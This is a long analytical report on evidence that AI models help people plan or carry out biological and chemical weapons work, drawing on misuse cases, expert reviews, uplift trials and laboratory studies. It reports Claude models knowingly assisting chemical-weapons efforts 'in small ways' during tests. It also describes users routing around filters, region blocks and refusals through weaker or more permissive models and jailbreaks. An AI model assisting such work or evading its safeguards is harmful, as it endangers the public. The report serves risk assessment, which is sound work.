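Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides a different kind of evidence. It describes five cases in which specialists used Claude for their own biology research, which could also support weapons development. The researchers got around controls meant to block users in regions where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

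The amount of help Claude gave varied widely. In one case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. The researcher used these models, which were among Anthropic's weakest, because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis, study ideas and study design.

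Opus 5, a much stronger model, did more in much less time. In about an hour, it drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The filters allowed the application because it focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

The filters did block a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The operator of the platform the scientists used then changed its software to send such requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude continued to help edit documents from the research. The other two cases, which involved toxins, went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe,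 not to block research on new compounds that might also become medicines.

In these cases, working scientists found Claude useful enough to return to it, even though they had to hide where they were. Because they were able to judge its output, this is some evidence of quality, although much of the value may have been in editing. Anthropic does not report whether any experiment worked or whether anyone funded the poxvirus proposal. The five cases are also among the most notable it found. A sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

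Two outside specialists reviewed the report before its release, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes beyond the report, since Anthropic said it could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the findings as real-world support for the concern that bad actors are covertly using advanced AI.

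### Errors and weak judgement

Expert readers have also found errors. A scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic and received an 8,000-word response. He told the Times that the protocol was not entirely accurate but could have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. A beginner would probably follow errors that a virologist might easily correct.

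Developers' expert panels have criticised models' judgement as much as their factual accuracy. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

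The experts' criticisms matter mainly for the higher threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's assessments, says one limitation of Mythos Preview is that it judges poorly how complex an experiment should be. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary on the system card, summarises the consensus that Mythos 5.1 can do most steps but leaves narrow gaps. Some experts rated it a knowledgeable specialist, but none rated it a world-leading expert.

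Models are getting closer to the CB-2 threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it called its decision on this threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model can fall short of CB-2 and still be dangerous in expert hands.

According to the same commentary, Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 because the model still makes enough mistakes that are hard to catch. If specialists looking for errors find them hard to catch, some of the transcripts that other specialists called accurate may contain unnoticed errors, which is a reason for caution about all the favourable verdicts.

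### Very few chemists

Chemistry has no public equivalent of the virology transcripts. The earliest expert assessment is in OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4. Specialists tested early versions of the model on several kinds of weapons, including chemical ones. They found that it could shorten a user's research time, but that its answers were often too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained factual errors. Longer answers were more likely to be inaccurate.

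Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* reported a February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" during tests. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* specifies that this happened when the models operated a computer through its graphical interface. The finding concerns the models' willingness to help and does not show that the chemistry was correct or that the help would have brought anyone closer to a weapon.

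The verdicts on stronger models come from very small panels. Two specialists in chemical-weapons defence examined Mythos Preview and found it a useful force multiplier but not capable of novel insights, according to *Section 2*, from the same third-party notes. Three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

Three readers are too few to show what chemists in general would think. If they had been chosen at random, a two-to-one split would be consistent with anywhere from about 9% to 99% of chemists agreeing with the majority. They were not, so the real uncertainty is greater.

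Outside critics who accept Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2 still object that it relies too heavily on subjective ratings from so few people, and they wanted an independent check. The system card describes external testing by the evaluation group METR for risks from autonomous behaviour, but has no such section on chemical and biological risks. More readers would help, although expert review is slow and developers now release new models every few months.

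Gupta and colleagues' specialists rated the instruction behind most of the chemical plans expert-level or better, but the model was unnamed. Most of the ChatGPT conversations in the Journal's report concerned poisons, so some probably involved chemistry, but the published accounts do not give separate verdicts for poisons and biological weapons. The public record therefore cannot establish how often a current model's instructions for making a chemical weapon would be correct.

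### How much an expert's verdict can establish

The cases differ in almost everything that affects how much weight they deserve.

| Case | Model and safeguards | Who judged | Standard | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND dialogues | Three models released in 2024 | The two researchers | Accuracy of guidance on one virus | A research paper |
| New York Times transcripts | Mostly public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | The scientists who supplied them, seven other experts, company staff | Realism and usefulness, with no common scale | Short extracts |
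| Wall Street Journal report | ChatGPT as sold, with some users getting past the filters | Unnamed experts in biology and terrorism | Accuracy | A second-hand summary of the verdict |
| BBC report on Kimi | Two jailbroken models | No specialist reported | None reported | Mindgard's blog post and interviews |
| Anthropic's five misuse cases | Several Claude models, as sold | Anthropic's investigators | Estimated uplift | Case summaries |
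| Chemistry review of Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, partly in a helpful-only version | Three chemists | Separate scores for feasibility and uplift | Scores and summarised comments |

None of these cases has a control group, so none can measure uplift. They can still provide evidence that an answer was correct.

Most of the press transcripts are also selected examples. If one conversation in 50 produces a dangerously good answer, a scientist who holds 100 conversations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one, and will naturally show that one to a journalist. That transcript proves that the model can give such an answer, but not that it usually does. An attacker can also try 100 times, but would then have to pick out the good answer.

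Selective publication can also make the models' output seem less dangerous than it was. Esvelt considered some of his conversations too dangerous to share, and the Times left out details for the same reason.

Almost everyone involved has an interest in the outcome. Mindgard's business is testing AI systems, so an alarming jailbreak is good publicity. The developers are judging their own products. Esvelt has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Axios also notes the long-running argument that AI leaders stoke fear to get regulation that suits them. Points on which opponents agree are therefore stronger evidence than either side's claims alone. Google and its critics appear to agree that much of the information was real, and Anthropic and its critics agree that Mythos 5.1 can help with known weapons.

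The best reply to all these doubts is that specialists can recognise a sound procedure without carrying it out. Virologists and chemists do this whenever they review a colleague's protocol, and for standard methods they are probably good at it. How far to trust their approval also depends on how often the model is wrong in the first place. Let $f$ be the share of a model's procedures that contain a fatal error and $m$ the chance that a reader misses it. If readers approve every sound procedure, the share of approved procedures that would fail is

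$$\frac{f m}{f m + (1 - f)}$$

Expert approval should count for more with a model of late 2026 than with the 2024 models in RAND's dialogues, because a stronger model makes fewer fatal errors for readers to miss. As a hypothetical example, suppose readers miss one fatal error in five. If 90% of a weak model's procedures are fatally flawed, 64% of those the readers approve will still fail. If only 20% of a stronger model's procedures are flawed, about 5% of those approved will fail.

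Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to spot. If readers missed half of the stronger model's fatal errors instead of a fifth, 11% of the approved procedures would fail. That is still far below the weak model's failure rate, so approval by specialists who know the method is fairly good evidence that a strong model's text is technically sound. It is poorer evidence that the text is complete enough for a beginner, because experts fill in missing steps as they read, often without noticing, and may call a procedure complete when a newcomer would get stuck.

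The press reports include the readers' verdicts but not how often those readers miss errors, so "deadly accurate" could mean that the answers were correct or that the readers missed the mistakes. Researchers could measure this error rate by mixing a model's answers with procedures written by people, planting known mistakes in some of them, and not telling the readers which are which. Harmless protocols would be enough for this test, so the results could be public.

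## Whether people write better plans with an unrestricted model

Paper-based uplift trials compare plans people write with a model to plans people write without one, a comparison that expert reviews lack. Two trials published in early 2024 found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. Later trials of stronger models found substantial gains on most biological tasks. But in Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview, every plan had at least one error that would make it fail.

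### How a trial on paper works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to write a plan using either the internet alone or the internet and the model. If volunteers could choose, the more technical ones might pick the model, and their skill would raise that group's scores. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Ideally, the graders do not know which plans were written with the model, because a grader who expects it to be useful may score those plans higher. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores, or sometimes their ratio.

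Hiding the groups from the graders is only partly effective. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that answers written with a model's help were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, so an attentive grader could often guess which group an answer came from. The volunteers always know which group they are in, so those without a model may try less hard.

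It is also getting harder to keep AI out of an internet-only group, because search engines now answer questions with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their internet-only participants use Google's plain web results. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which shows how much language models have added in total. A developer deciding whether to release another model may care more about what that model adds to the ones people already have. Reflection AI therefore compared its Beam model with another open-weight model rather than with the internet alone.

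The choice of model version matters most, because refusals can lower the scores of people who have the model.

### The null results of 2024

In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet and one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

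Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores as a geometric mean:

$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{\text{biological feasibility} \times \text{operational feasibility}}$$

A plan with perfect biology (9) and hopeless logistics (1) gets a 3 on this measure, while an ordinary average would give it a 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack needs both.

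Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower, according to the summary *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experts considered none of the plans viable, and all of them fell between "untenable" and "problematic", according to the same summary. RAND concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning such an attack.

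The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models still had their safeguards, and refusals hindered the teams even though their briefing included advice on jailbreaks. RAND also thought differences in the teams' skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did.

With so few teams, only an enormous effect would have stood out from those differences. A common approximation for the smallest true difference that a trial will detect four times out of five is

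$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $d$ is in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. With four teams on each side, $d$ is about 2. An effect that large would mean that about 98% of the plans written with a model scored higher than the average plan written without one. The approximation understates the required effect for groups this small.

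OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and typically took about three hours in total. A specialist graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed the scores.

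Only the biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past its refusals. A refusal or technical error appeared in about 10% of their conversations, compared with 1% of the biologists'.

On a 10-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing several outcomes, although it noted that total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. With 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it might have missed a moderate gain.

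The trial cannot show whether experts benefit more from a model than students do, because the biologists had both more expertise and a less restricted model. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 without tools such as web browsing, so the model was probably less useful than it would have been with them.

OpenAI argued that ordinary significance tests suit this kind of work poorly because they are designed to avoid false alarms, while a warning system should prioritize detecting real dangers. The two null results are therefore weak evidence that the models of 2023 gave no help, and they are not evidence about the models of 2026.

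### Anthropic's trials without safeguards

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported a two-day trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The group with only internet access scored an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The uplift for the older Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53 times on the same rubric.

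The ranking suggests that stronger models help more. But the measured gap between the two newer models may be larger than the real one, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was just below the lower threshold. Anthropic considered this too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger protections.

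A ratio is an awkward threshold because it depends heavily on the comparison group. When people with only the internet score 25%, even a perfect plan scores four times as much, so no model could have reached the fivefold threshold in this trial. If the internet-only group had averaged 15%, the same 63% score would have been an uplift of 4.2 times. A few weak or strong participants in a group of eight to ten can shift the average that much.

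Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to RAND's null result and notes how much models improved between late 2023 and mid-2025. That improvement probably explains much of the difference between the results. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards, set a different task and used a different rubric, so comparing the two trials does not isolate the effect of a better model.

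### Why graders count critical failures separately

Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical failure, an error that would stop the plan from working. People with the model made substantially fewer than people without it.

A plan can score well and still fail because a rubric gives credit for each part, while a procedure works only if all its essential parts are right. Suppose a rubric has 96 points. A plan could earn 90 and fail because it gets one essential step wrong. Another plan that gets every essential step right but leaves out a lot of useful detail could rank lower, with 60 points, even though a skilled person could make it work.

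Graders have dealt with this in several ways. OpenAI's graders gave no credit for later steps in a category if the participant had missed a preliminary one. The UK's AISI uses a 10-point scale on which any score below five means an essential component is missing. Anthropic counts critical failures and reports them alongside the score.

Anthropic's most detailed count is in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical-failure checks, and failing any one check meant the procedure would not work.

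Twelve people used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. The Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. Its protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group and 5.6 in an earlier trial of Opus 4.5. The best protocol had two, and nobody wrote a complete one.

These numbers are too small to support fine comparisons. Opus 4.6 is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4.5, but its users had more critical failures. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three. This may explain part of the difference, and chance could explain the rest.

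An average of 4.3 failures in 18 checks means that people passed about 76% of them. If every check were an independent test with that chance of success, the probability of passing all 18 would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{4.3}{18}\right)^{18} \approx 0.7\%$$

Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. At exactly 1.8, the same calculation gives a 15% chance of a protocol with no critical failures. A modest further fall in the average could therefore mean that some people succeed where nobody did before. The checks are not independent, because someone who misunderstands one part of the procedure will probably fail several related checks. That would make protocols with no critical failures more common than calculated.

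A specialist might spot and correct some critical failures, and a real attacker could spend months on a plan instead of 16 hours. But a rubric covers only the errors its writers thought of, and a protocol that passes every check might still fail in a laboratory. Anthropic warns that this kind of work is difficult even for experts. Other studies, such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), have tested volunteers in a laboratory.

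Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with extra tools. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, and each scored at least as well as the median participant who had used the model. On this task, then, trained biologists added little to what the model could do alone.

A second exercise gave ten similar biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan for a catastrophic biological agent. The outside graders judged no plan both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. But specialists using the same model in expert red teaming consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. The specialists could presumably reject bad ideas themselves, while the less specialised biologists needed the model's help to do so.

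### Beginners with ordinary chatbots

Zhang and colleagues tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, using public models from 2025 with their safeguards in place. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered mostly short questions from several biology benchmarks, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks either entirely with models or entirely without them. When models were allowed, participants could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

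The headline result is that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. In the adjusted results, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The gain is still large, and on some tests it took beginners past the experts:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while virologists scored 22.2%.
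- On SecureBio's human-pathogen test, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%.
- On its molecular-biology test, they scored 25.3% with models, below the experts' 32.5%.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to models, so this does not show that the beginners had become better biologists.

Models alone often did better than beginners with access to them. On the molecular-biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of beginners who could use it. Some participants evidently received a correct answer and did not use it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

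The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, on which beginners with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. The researchers think the back-and-forth between person and model helped. But a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, so some of the advantage may have come from leaked answers. The researchers stopped collecting data on this test early.

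The models gave no measurable help on the task most like a weapons plan, a long virology design problem. Beginners scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone received the published paper that described the method, which may have removed the need for a model to find it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused, so the result is hard to interpret. It still suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from models finding and explaining the right source.

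The study's most quoted finding about safeguards, that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past them, counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote. Some of these participants may have met few refusals or not mentioned them. Most of the tasks were exam questions, not requests for a weapon. Participants could also switch models, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which had refused most of SecureBio's human-pathogen test. The finding is good evidence that safeguards did little to keep beginners from this kind of knowledge in 2025, but much weaker evidence about openly harmful requests.

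AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet. The confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This does not mean that they were almost five times as likely to succeed. If a share $p_0$ of the internet-only group wrote feasible protocols, odds 4.7 times as high imply a share of

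$$p_1 = \frac{4.7\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + 4.7\,p_0}$$

AISI reports the result only as odds, which could mean quite different levels of danger. If 5% succeeded without a model, about 20% would succeed with one, or four times as many. If half succeeded without a model, 82% would succeed with one, or 1.6 times as many.

In AISI's study, beginners wrote some feasible protocols, while in Anthropic's, trained biologists wrote none that was complete. The studies' different standards explain at least part of this difference. A protocol can score five out of ten on AISI's scale, with all its essential components present, and still contain an error that one of Anthropic's 18 checks would catch. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, since Anthropic chose a virus that it describes as challenging. AISI's standard is more credible than one never tested in a laboratory, because AISI has had some model-written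 protocols tried in one to check that its scale reflects what works.

### The largest trial

Gupta and colleagues ran by far the largest of these trials and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. They tested an unnamed model before its release, collecting attack plans from 527 people with some relevant education but no degree in the field. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had helped.

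The researchers divided participants in each domain into three groups. The first spent a day planning with the internet, then revised the plan with the model on a second day. The second had only the internet and stopped after the first day. The third had the model from the start. The researchers could then measure separately how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one.

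Uplift counted as material only if it passed the study's threshold in both comparisons, so a model that greatly helped people write new plans but did little for existing ones would not have qualified. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved plans in one comparison and significantly worsened them in the other.

In the revision comparison, nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra time. Requiring an effect in both comparisons reduces the risk of wrongly crediting the model for that improvement.

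Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans but did not improve the technical side. Experts put the average chance that a model-assisted plan would lead to the release of a weapon at 23% for radiological plans, 11% for chemical ones and 7% for biological ones. Each figure comes from whichever panel, technical or operational, was more pessimistic. After the developers changed the model's training and filters, it no longer exceeded any of the thresholds in a repeat trial.

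The table applies the earlier approximation to the trials that compared whole groups of people. Corrections for testing several outcomes would raise these minimums.

| Trial | Safeguards | Group size with and without the model | Smallest difference reliably detectable, in standard deviations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | In place | 4 and 4 teams, for each model | 2.0 | No significant difference |
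| OpenAI, biologists | Version without refusals | 25 and 25 | 0.8 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, students | In place | 25 and 25 | 0.8 | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Removed | 8 to 10 in each | 1.3 to 1.4 | 63% against 25% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Helpful-only | 12 and 6 | 1.4 | Significantly better protocols |
| Gupta and colleagues, new biological plans | Pre-release model, before mitigation | 49 and 90 | 0.5 | No material uplift |

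The null result for biology from Gupta and colleagues therefore deserves more weight than the null results from 2024. The table is also a reason for caution about the positive results, because very small trials that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size. The benefit of Opus 4 may have been real but smaller than 38 percentage points.

The trials also set different tasks. Gupta and colleagues required a plan for a whole attack, from obtaining materials to releasing the weapon, while AISI and Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial required a single laboratory protocol. A model could greatly help a beginner with the protocol and still leave them with a poor overall plan. The unnamed model may also have been weaker in biology than Anthropic's.

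### Comparisons that developers no longer make

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports no new comparison with an internet-only group. The company already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, so another such trial would not change which safeguards it applies. It now concentrates on the higher threshold, CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, urges the company to expand its tests with people and to work with third parties on new ones.

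The card describes two smaller exercises. In the first, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent. The model contributed a lot to the design, but graders rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and logistics. The fellows also found they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

In the second exercise, which was defensive, five biologists with PhDs each worked with someone skilled at using language models. Each team had 16 hours to find a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and their teams scored slightly higher than the other three. But graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists' teams, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

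This suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise, although there were only five teams. The specialists still noticed a technical trade-off that was missing from the model's answers. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tested this by working without it.

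## Whether people succeed in the laboratory with an unrestricted model

In planning trials, beginners wrote better protocols with a model than without one, but they did not have to carry them out. Only a few studies have tested people in the laboratory. In the largest, beginners using the best models of mid-2025 with filters off were no more likely than those without models to complete a set of tasks like those needed to build a virus. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. A later analysis of the participants' conversations suggests that the models helped so little partly because they gave wrong advice.

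### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA.

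The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They included o3, the Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available partway through the study. The models ran without safety classifiers. The researchers do not report removing the models' trained refusals, but the tasks were harmless, so refusals probably had little effect.

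Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could read online forums but not post, and they had nobody to ask for help. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models before random assignment.

Scientists measured each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from. This avoids the main weakness of expert review, because an error that a reviewer would miss still ruins the sample.

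Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
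| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

### Why a moderate effect remains possible

Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The interval for the full core sequence is so wide that the data are compatible with models cutting the number of successes to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

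The width comes from having only nine successes in total. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can shift such a result. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, and the headline result would have been a small lead for that group.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

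A very large effect is much less likely. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, so the true success rate with models is unlikely to be above about 13%, far below the 40% in the researchers' plan.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of beginners can do a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28% could do it with a model, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

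The analysis estimated about an 86% probability of some benefit. This result is suggestive, but it covers a single task, and the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. For the whole core sequence, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The five people who finished without a model also matter for the risk, because experts had disagreed before the trial about whether beginners could do this work at all. It seems a few can, given eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and the internet.

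### Where the models helped

The clearest benefit was in cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average, and typically in three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. In the full group, the difference narrowly missed significance. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so one significant result is only moderate evidence.

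Models also helped people get started. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed each step except the last one in the cloning task. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16.)

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at every step. The researchers' analysis accounts for this by looking at how far each person got. For each task, it gave a probability between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further.

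Getting further without finishing is of little use to someone who has only eight weeks. The trial was too short to show whether an attacker with a year would turn the same progress into a finished product or stay stuck at the same difficult step.

### Where the models failed

Cloning was the only task on which the model group did worse. Before the bench work, participants had to analyse DNA sequences on a computer and choose the right pieces and reagents. The models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but did not request the correct ones any sooner.

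Cloning seems to account for the disappointing headline result. About 14 people with models produced the virus, compared with about nine without. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so these people needed only cloning to complete the full sequence. Four of the roughly 14 with models also completed cloning, as did five of the roughly nine without.

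*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by a team from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested cloning materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most seemed to have failed in the laboratory work.

The notebooks show, however, that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied a bench success rate of 21%.

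If all 60 had made the right choice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and so would have done better at the laboratory work too. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore describe 41% as the highest the rate could be.

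Their recount covers only the model group, so people with only the internet may have made the same wrong choices just as often. In that case the models didn't make people's choices worse, but they also didn't help with a step that needed no manual skill and should have suited them well.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In December 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported a much smaller trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The researchers do not report switching off any safeguards.

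Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without.

Even the first-attempt result could easily be due to chance. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish on the first attempt anyway, at least three of those four would be in the model group about one time in four. The researchers also helped people who were stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. Most people without the model eventually finished the procedure, so it was too easy to distinguish the groups well.

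The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see through a camera. They found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down. The volunteers also had to find the useful part of each answer and match it to the machine in front of them, which a benchmark question doesn't test.

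### The UK institute's laboratory work

AISI has the best public evidence that a protocol written by a model can be correct. In late 2024, models first produced protocols that scored as feasible on AISI's 10-point scale. The institute then had a selection of protocols tested in a laboratory, and they proved feasible. It does not report how many were tested, who carried them out or how it selected them. If experienced scientists did the work, as seems likely, the result shows that the protocols were sound but not that a beginner could have followed them.

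AISI also reports that in its internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures and mentions no comparison group. The first finding is hard to interpret without one, because most of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at cell culture without a model.

The second finding may mean that talking to the model helped people succeed, or that people who were doing well stayed engaged and had more to ask about. In Active Site's trial, heavier users of the models were not significantly more successful at cell culture. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use, so the two studies do not really conflict.

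### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

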